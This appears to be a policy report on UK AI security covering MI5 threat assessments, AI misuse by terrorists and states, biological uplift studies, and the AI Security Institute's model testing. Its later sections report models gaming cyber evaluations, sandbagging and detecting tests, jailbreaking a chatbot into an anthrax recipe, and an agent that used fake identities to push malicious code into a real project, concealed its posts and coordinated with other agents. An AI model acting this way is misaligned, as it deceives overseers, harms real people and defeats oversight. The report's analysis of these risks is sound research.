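The best-known objection is based on the dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that the government published in September 2002. The dossier drew on assessments that the Joint Intelligence Committee had agreed. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, and that it did not make clear enough how thin that intelligence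 was.

Butler also described how specialists in what is now Defence Intelligence had objected in writing that the draft dossier was too certain about Iraq's chemical weapons. Their superiors overruled them because of a new MI6 report, which MI6 considered too sensitive for the specialists to see. MI6 withdrew the report as unreliable in July 2003. Butler thought the people best able to judge the report should have been shown it. Readers of the dossier could not have known that anyone had objected.

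Butler also found that analysts tended to overreact to past errors, such as underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became the "prevailing wisdom". AI analysts are under similar pressure. In 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated attacks were unlikely, but within six months that judgement looked doubtful. After an experience like that, analysts will be tempted to assume the worst about the next model. They would also be less likely to be challenged, because few officials know enough about AI to object.

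Some safeguards already exist. The post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment was created because Butler recommended it, and the rule about separating evidence from assumption would have improved the Iraq assessments, though it would not have got the secret report to the specialists. AITAC therefore also needs a rule that people with the relevant technical knowledge see the evidence behind a judgement. For example, if an MI5 source claims that a group used a model to design a pathogen, a biologist with the right clearance should read the source's actual words.

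Recording dissent is harder. American intelligence estimates include disagreements between agencies, and the October 2002 estimate included the State Department's doubts that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Congress still authorised the war that month. Butler did not recommend copying the American practice, and warned that too many caveats and notes of dissent could make an assessment harder to understand. A sensible compromise is to record a disagreement in the main text when it would change what a minister does, and to say what evidence would settle it.

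Other bodies can provide further protection by continuing to publish. If the AI Security Institute keeps releasing its own test results, outsiders can compare them with what ministers say in AITAC's name. This check works even if AITAC's managers dislike dissent, so it is probably more useful than any internal procedure. "A single version of the truth" is a good aim if it means one document that shows the arguments, but it would be dangerous if the AI Security Institute had to stop publishing results that conflicted with it.

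### Terrorists' use of AI

McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and their methods of attack. This was only partly new, because he had already said in McCallum (2025), *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, that some would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and the study of targets. In the 2026 speech he did not say how many cases there were or whether AI had made any of the plots more dangerous, so the public cannot tell if the problem has grown.

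Some cases of such use are public. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend, and its replies encouraged him when he described his plan. American investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives.

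It is hard to say how much AI mattered in either case. Chail might have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, and people found bomb-making instructions online long before chatbots existed. A model can save a would-be attacker time, answer follow-up questions and translate foreign sources. People who would otherwise have got stuck early are likely to gain the most. McCallum seemed to have such people in mind when he said that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift in the AI era" unless governments put effective guardrails in place (CNN, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026).

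MI5 has many such people to watch. Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reported that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in the UK and that this had helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack. Nothing in the report suggests that AI played a part, but a teenager with no training or money is a good example of someone whose plans an obliging chatbot could improve. The company that runs the chatbot would also have a record of every question the teenager asked, which could help the police.

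AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* cites a news bulletin that Islamic State supporters circulated after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert venue, with an entirely AI-generated presenter in a helmet and combat fatigues. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the council, argued that any militant group with internet access could now make highly personalised content. She welcomed AITAC, but thought McCallum had said too little about the social media algorithms that determine who sees such material.

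Pandith is probably right about the algorithms, because the evidence that personalised messages are more persuasive is weak. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political questions with AI models. The models changed people's opinions, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little. Packing the conversation with factual claims added much more, even though many of those claims were wrong. Changing someone's opinion about tax or housing is very different from making them willing to kill, so the study doesn't rule out that tailoring works on the few people recruiters want. But it suggests that AITAC should ask for evidence of recruitment before treating large numbers of AI videos as a major threat.

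Drones are the "new twist" in McCallum's account. An ordinary small drone depends on a pilot and a radio link, which defenders can often jam. Software that recognises places or objects lets a drone continue when the link fails, and the war in Ukraine has led manufacturers to develop it quickly. The danger for the UK is that this software becomes standard in cheap commercial drones. Much of the relevant AI is small and runs on the drone, so safeguards in chatbots such as Claude or ChatGPT do not stop it. Controls on drone sales and physical protection at airports and power stations are more likely to help.

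Some critics found the speech overdone. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, complained that it "read like the script of a spy movie". It is reasonable to worry that new technology will distract MI5 from older dangers. McCallum anticipated part of the complaint by saying that thirty years of reading threat reports had left him "not easy to alarm".

### Hostile states

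MI5 now spends more on countering state threats than it did during the Cold War, and its caseload has quadrupled in ten years. McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one". He said the expulsion of 1,000 Russian officials from embassies had forced Moscow to rely on volunteers and criminals, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Iran also uses criminals, and operations linked to it had led to more than 50 arrests in the UK, many over plots against Jewish communities. McCallum's concern about China was espionage, including in universities.

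The plots that CNN listed are mostly old-fashioned crimes. They involve arson, sabotage and an explosive-laden drone meant for a cargo plane, and neither CNN nor Reuters mentioned any use of AI in them. A state doesn't need a frontier model to pay a petty criminal to start a fire in a warehouse. AI could still help with parts of the work, such as finding recruits online and writing to hundreds of them in good English, which would partly make up for the officers Russia has lost. Outside cyber attacks, this kind of help seems a more likely use of AI in the near future than anything exotic.

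States' use of AI for surveillance and propaganda is better documented. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for monitoring social media for protests in Western countries. Here, too, the AI did routine office work, such as fixing code and drafting sales material. OpenAI could see this activity because the users were its customers.

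It can be difficult even to show that a state is involved. In November 2023, just before Armistice Day, a faked recording spread online in which a convincing imitation of the voice of Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, spoke dismissively of the commemorations. Khan said it had nearly caused serious disorder, but the public never learned who made it. A foreign intelligence service or one person with a laptop could have produced it. MI5's centre for state threats and AITAC would both have an interest in such a recording, and they will need to agree in advance which of them leads.

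### Biological weapons

McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters. This potential had not yet been realised, he added, according to CNN. That is true in the sense that there is no publicly known biological attack involving AI. If McCallum meant that current models don't help enough to matter, that is a much stronger claim, and researchers have tried to test it directly.

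In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the group without it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

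This trial is the best single piece of evidence on the subject because it measured how well people did practical laboratory work. It is weaker evidence than the headline result suggests, because so few people in either group succeeded that it could hardly have detected a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The result does rule out the most alarming possibility, that a 2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

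Tests of written work are more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its testing, found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virus-laboratory procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The leading models also beat scientists with doctorates at diagnosing problems in experiments.

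The two sets of findings are compatible. A beginner can learn the steps from a written plan, but much laboratory skill comes from practice and from watching other people. Models that can suggest a fix from a photograph of a failed experiment may gradually close some of this gap. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that the AI Security Institute had found that the models it tested performed better on biology questions but still struggled to carry out a common genetic design task from start to finish.

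### Who would gain most

Experts disagree with McCallum's emphasis more than with his ranking. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian* that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She said information was only part of the problem, and know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remained big barriers.

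Made-up figures show why the other barriers matter. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the right information, a 10% chance of having the practical skill, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials and equipment, and a 10% chance of delivering the weapon effectively. If these are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.1%. An AI model that supplies perfect information raises this only to 0.2%. If its guidance also triples the group's chance of having the practical skill, the overall chance rises to 0.6%. That is still small for one group, but it is six times the original chance, and more groups may try once they hear that it has become easier.

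History gives Lentzos some support, though the evidence here is only two cases, both of which predate AI. In each, expertise was the limiting factor. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s failed, and it instead used a chemical weapon to kill people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist in a government laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years.

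MI5's choice of whom to watch depends on whether AI gives more help to beginners or to people who are already trained. If beginners gain most, investigators should worry about angry teenagers who ask chatbots about diseases. If trained people do, a disaffected laboratory technician or a hostile state's weapons programme is a much greater danger. The present evidence suggests that trained people gain more, but it comes largely from models that have since been overtaken, so AITAC would be unwise to dismiss the risk from beginners.

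Developers have become more cautious as their models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, and a higher one for models that could help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

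A company that treats its model as over a threshold is taking a precaution and does not necessarily have proof that the model works as a weapons adviser. The companies also assess their own models. But developers have commercial reasons to avoid expensive safeguards, so adopting them is some evidence that the risk is real. Together with the AI Security Institute's results, this makes it hard to rely on the 2025 trial as reassurance about the models of late 2026.

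Some people are certainly trying to misuse AI. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, wrote that Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking its model Claude for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Five is a tiny number compared with Claude's total use, and users may hide their location for innocent reasons, such as living where the service is not available. But Anthropic can count only the cases it notices, and it cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

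MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to a bioweapon") reported that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. It also described an experiment in which researchers turned a drug-discovery program towards harmful substances and got 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The molecules existed only as designs on a computer, and they were chemicals, which cannot spread from person to person as a virus can, though people often cite the experiment as proof of how easy bioweapons have become to make.

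In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses. Guerra argued for building layered defences before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. These could include customer checks by companies that make DNA to order, safeguards in AI models, and faster detection of outbreaks. The argument is persuasive mainly because most of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so they would be worth having even if the sceptics are right about AI. Specialised biology models need particular attention, since Clare and colleagues reported that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

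AITAC could improve on the public debate because it can see material that academics cannot. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*, the risk is hard to assess because "much of the relevant research is classified". MI5 analysts can compare a model's test results with what the agencies know about foreign weapons programmes and terrorists who have shown an interest in disease.

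AITAC will have good reasons to publish very little of its assessments. A terrorist would learn from a detailed assessment which models are most helpful and which obstacles have defeated other people. AITAC could still publish a probability and a confidence rating for a narrow question, such as whether a terrorist group will attempt a biological attack in the UK with AI's help by the end of 2028. This would reveal nothing useful to terrorists, and hospitals and laboratories would learn much more from it than from "not yet realised".

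## The AI Security Institute and its ties to the agencies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) provides most of the British government's first-hand knowledge of frontier models and lends experts to MI5's new assessment centre. AISI's staff test models, brief ministers, advise allied governments and study ways to make AI systems safer. The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

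### From Downing Street to the Cabinet Office

AISI traces back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development was "surprising even to them", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature published in The Star. The government had a Foundation Model Taskforce that year, named after the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the Bletchley Park summit.

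Sunak's government put the institute in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GCHQ had many of the right skills, but putting the institute in an intelligence agency would have been awkward. The agencies generally recruit only British citizens and vet them for months, whereas AISI wanted people from AI companies and universities around the world. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), is a 25-year-old American who chose the job over San Francisco. AISI also publishes a lot, which the agencies do not. And a developer may well hesitate to give an unreleased model to GCHQ, whose legal functions include hacking.

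In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government abolished the science department, divided its work among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had regarded the science department as a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic. The move has the advantage of putting AISI in the same department as the officials who support the National Security Council. But the Cabinet Office also took over getting civil servants to use AI, so it now both promotes the technology and contains the institute that looks for its faults.

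AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, left in autumn 2025, and Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would be the new director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

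### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He announced a new team on criminal misuse, which AISI would run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The government said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quoted Kyle as saying, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

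The timing probably explains much of the change. A few days earlier, the UK had declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and ministers were presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth. TechRadar noted that the government's January 2025 AI plans did not use the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". In that climate, "security" was easier to defend than "safety" because it suggests protection from enemies rather than restrictions on companies.

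### Work with the security bodies

The NCSC appears to be AISI's closest partner among the security bodies. Its specialists advise on the design of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AISI lets models attempt attacks and measures whether they get through. NCSC staff help victims of real attacks, so they have a better idea than AISI's testers of what a British company's network looks like. The two bodies also publish joint advice for defenders.

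A Dstl chemist at Porton Down can judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, which AISI could not safely ask a university to find out. But officials have disclosed very little about Dstl's partnership with AISI. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers only to "defence science agencies" that, like the NCSC, help AISI to follow new developments and prepare for cyber threats.

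The criminal misuse work with the Home Office deals with more ordinary harm. In early 2026 AISI published a way to measure how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. It has also worked with other parts of government on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Testing whether a model can produce these images is legally difficult because making one is normally a crime, even for a researcher, and the Home Office is the department best placed to resolve this. These crimes get far less attention than biological weapons, although they are likely to harm many more people in the next few years.

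People also move between AISI and the agencies. The Star reported that AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies, though there is no public figure for how many are on loan. Beaumont is the most prominent example. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* suggested the appointment would strengthen AISI's focus on national security and its partnerships with the agencies. A director from GCHQ has contacts there and the clearance to discuss classified matters with them. But Beaumont stayed for less than a year, and neither of the two people now in charge came to AISI from an intelligence agency.

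### One model's route through AISI

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It receives models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Shepparton News reported, so Anthropic could have refused access.

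AISI then needs more help from the developer to test the model properly. Companies normally add filters that block requests for help with hacking or weapons. AISI has to switch these off to measure what a model can do without them, and it can do so only because developers treat it as a trusted partner. Other tests leave the filters on and measure how hard they are to defeat. In a demonstration for the New York Times, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, and four testers sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a full recipe. Developers do not tell AISI how they train their leading models, so it has limited knowledge of what went into the models it tests.

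The agencies contribute what they know about threats, and in practice this work overlaps with the testing. After a cyber test, for example, MI5 and the NCSC can say which hostile groups could obtain the model and how many British organisations have networks as weak as the simulated one. This step depends on consent too, since each agency decides how much secret material to share and with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) confirmed that AISI works with "the national security community" but gave no details.

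AISI sends its findings to the developer and to officials, and publishes some of them. It released its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Developers have good reason to listen, because AISI finds faults they can fix before criminals discover them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders cannot check whether it ever softens a finding to protect its access. There is no evidence that it does, but any tester that depends on developers' goodwill will feel pressure to do so.

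The developer makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and if it had wanted to release the model, AISI could only have advised against it.

The American government can also interrupt the process at the first step. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, none of which AISI had tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites *Politico* reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American officials finished their own review. The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Kelly added that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not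 submitted a model to AISI.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could share models with AISI again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By then the new models were already on sale. AISI can buy access to a public model like any other customer, but it gets the version with the filters on and can no longer persuade the developer to fix something before release.

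Companies also decide what to disclose to Parliament. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about redactions in a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had written the report with access to Anthropic's internal data. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White declined to give the committee the full text, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. White also praised the company's partnership with AISI.

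### What the tests have found

Many of AISI's cyber tests are short puzzles in which a model has to find a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers grade each puzzle by how much experience a person would need to solve it. The ranges are much longer because they imitate a real intrusion, in which the attacker has to break in, steal passwords, move between machines and find something worth taking, and can fail at any point.

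| Published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Short tasks at the level of an apprentice in cyber security | Success rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025 |
| April 2026 | "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which takes a skilled person about 20 hours | Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it |
| December 2026 | "Zero Energy", a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

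The apprentice-level figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, included other results that looked more worrying. In 2025 a model first completed an expert-level task that could require up to ten years' experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, which would mean an eightfold increase in two years. By spring 2026 AISI was reporting faster doubling. If the length doubled every four months, it would increase 64-fold in two years.

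Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%, so the figure is not much use for comparing models. The three successes do prove that the attack is possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, and on 1 December it published the results for the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models found routes into the network that the designers had not put there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. This is much firmer evidence than three successes in ten, because a model with a true success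 rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty.

The price may matter more than the speed. A skilled security tester would probably charge more than $50 for the first hour, and a criminal who can try to break into a network for $50 can afford to try many. The runs also closely resemble the fully automated attacks that the NCSC judged unlikely up to 2027, although they took place in a simulation.

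For now, the filters on commercial models keep most criminals from using these abilities. The filters have improved. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. But by December 2025 the testers had found a way past the protections of every system they had tested. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. According to a July 2026 post on AISI's blog, the leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027.

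### What a controlled test does not show

Zero Energy had better defences than earlier ranges, but no security team was watching it. A real company might notice the intruder and disconnect the machine. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9. The result is therefore strong evidence about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when nobody is trying to stop it, but little evidence about what an ordinary customer could do with the public version against a well-run bank.

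Test scores can also be too high because the model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find the answer in a file the testers left behind, which a careless tester would count as a successful attack. AISI now checks records of what models did as well as whether they succeeded, but a long run can produce far more text than anyone can read closely.

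Test scores can also be too low because testers normally limit how much computing power a model can use on a task. AISI found that models solved harder tasks when the limit was raised. A foreign intelligence service with a large budget could use more computing power than the testers allowed, so a test with a tight limit would underestimate the threat from that service.

A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can infer this much could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. Until such methods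 are reliable, a safety test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem.

Even a perfect test of a model cannot show how many people will try to misuse it, how determined they will be, or whether their victims have installed recent software updates. The government acknowledged this limit in a December 2025 press release, where it described the trends report as neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. It also stated that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests, and no such behaviour was known until about seven months later.

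### The tests that reached real people

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the models access to the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what they found.

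An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, presumably because this might help it solve the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

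AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of the ten were runs of Mythos 5, about 21% of that model's 43 runs, and the other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to other settings. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions explain at most part of the behaviour.

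AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff could still stop the agents once they knew about the problem, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, so this was not a loss of control in the full sense. But the alert came three days after the first unauthorised action. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the tests as they ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

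The institute published its account in August and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring with help from the NCSC, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also based a new test on the failure, and in late September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

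AISI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing report in such detail. The episode still weakens one argument for government testing, that a public body will be more careful with dangerous models than a company in a hurry. AISI runs the most capable models without their filters, so a mistake there could be worse than the same mistake by an ordinary user.

### Arguments over the security focus

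Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the new name and the Dstl partnership as soon as Kyle announced them. Khlaaf saw them as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and feared that AISI would check such systems superficially and give them a "clean chit before they are ready". For example, models used in defence can leak sensitive data from their training. Khlaaf also argued that evaluators needed to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more concerned about the decision to leave out bias.

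Beaumont's appointment later in 2025 revived the complaint. MLex, in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted it as a step away from safety and towards security and defence.

AISI's published work shows little drift. Since the change of name, its researchers have studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they flatter their users and how much they raise productivity at work. It has also funded 60 outside projects on preventing misalignment through a £27 million programme. But the critics are right about bias, since none of the posts listed on its blog up to late October 2026 is about discrimination. AISI offers no help to people who are wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by a faulty model.

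With about 100 technical staff, AISI probably does more good by concentrating on work that nobody else in Britain can do. Very few organisations can test whether an unreleased model helps with a biological weapon, because this requires the developer's cooperation, secure premises and advice from experts on such weapons. The data-protection and equality regulators already have legal powers over discrimination, and many universities study it. The case for AISI's focus would be more convincing if the government had given those regulators some of the same technical talent.

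Supporters of the security focus also point to its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI had drawn top technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. The Star reported that most staff can earn at most £145,000 a year and that many had given up multimillion-dollar packages. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The connection with national security presumably helps AISI recruit staff and get access to models, because a company can more easily justify sharing a model, both to its shareholders and to Washington, when the recipient is a partner against hackers and terrorists rather than a would-be regulator. September's interruption showed that this advantage is limited.

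The Institute also has influence at the top of government. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote directly to the Prime Minister, and Downing Street published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in the Danish newspaper article *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, called the letter ominous and wrote that it sent a chill down Burnham's spine. According to Fischer-Nielsen's summary, a new advance had sped up AI development and the people behind it risked losing control. A body concerned only with hackers and terrorists would have had little reason to send such a letter, so it is further evidence that the Institute did not drop its old concerns when it changed its name.

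Khlaaf's point about independence has proved better founded than the fear of a military takeover. AISI has formal partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and relies on the developers for its most valuable material. It has taken some precautions, such as having its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sell his stake after joining. But the sale removed only his personal conflict of interest, and the institute still needs to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

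### Plans to put AISI into law

No Act of Parliament mentions AISI's functions. Ministers created it, renamed it and moved it between departments by administrative decision, and could close it in the same way. In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation that would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. By November 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirmed that month that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

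Kyle's promise combined two changes that Parliament could make separately. The first, giving AISI a permanent existence in law, would make it harder to close and could protect its right to publish bad news. That alone would not have helped in September 2026, when the problem was access. To secure access, Parliament would have to make the second change and require developers to submit their models, with a penalty that matters to companies based in California. The strongest penalty available is probably to bar untested models from the British market. This could work against a company that wants British customers, but it would not pressure the developer of a model like Mythos Preview, which was not intended for public release.

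A legal duty might also reduce developers' cooperation with AISI. They currently switch off filters for its testers and discuss weaknesses with them fairly openly, but a company that expects its answers to lead to a ban will have its lawyers write them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. One way to avoid the problem is to let a separate regulator demand a test when a company refuses one, and to keep AISI as the adviser that carries it out. If Smith's reading is correct, the AI amendment to the cyber bill might create something like this, but only for developers whose models essential services depend on.

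Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British testing companies meet a recognised standard, and that it study how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI could do both without access to unreleased models or the US government's permission. Helping testing companies would take it well beyond security research, however, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, who already have more models to test than a year ago and less time to test them.

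## Cyber defence and the protection of AI developers

AISI measures what a model can do to a practice network, while the NCSC has to help the owners of real networks, many of whom run old software, employ few specialists and cannot shut systems down for long. Much of this work is getting owners to fix flaws before somebody exploits them. Frontier AI speeds up some parts of exploiting and fixing flaws far more than others. More recently, the agencies have also begun helping AI companies protect their models from theft and sabotage.

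### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 predates frontier AI, but its dates are public and it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing. According to Microsoft, the attack program came from the US National Security Agency, which had kept the flaw for its own use, as GCHQ also does with some flaws. On 14 March Microsoft released a software update, or patch, that closed the flaw. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack program. On 12 May hackers whom the UK later linked to North Korea used it in ransomware that spread between computers by itself. Hospitals had had 59 days to install the patch, but many had not done so.

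AI would affect each stage of such a case differently:

| Stage | What AI does for the attacker | What AI does for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds flaws faster, especially in code that anyone can read | Finds them faster too, and can also search private code |
| Disclosure to the software's maker | Makes it likelier that an attacker finds the same flaw while it is still secret | Very little, because people still have to agree on what to publish and when |
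| Patch | Works out the flaw from the patch | Helps to write and test the repair |
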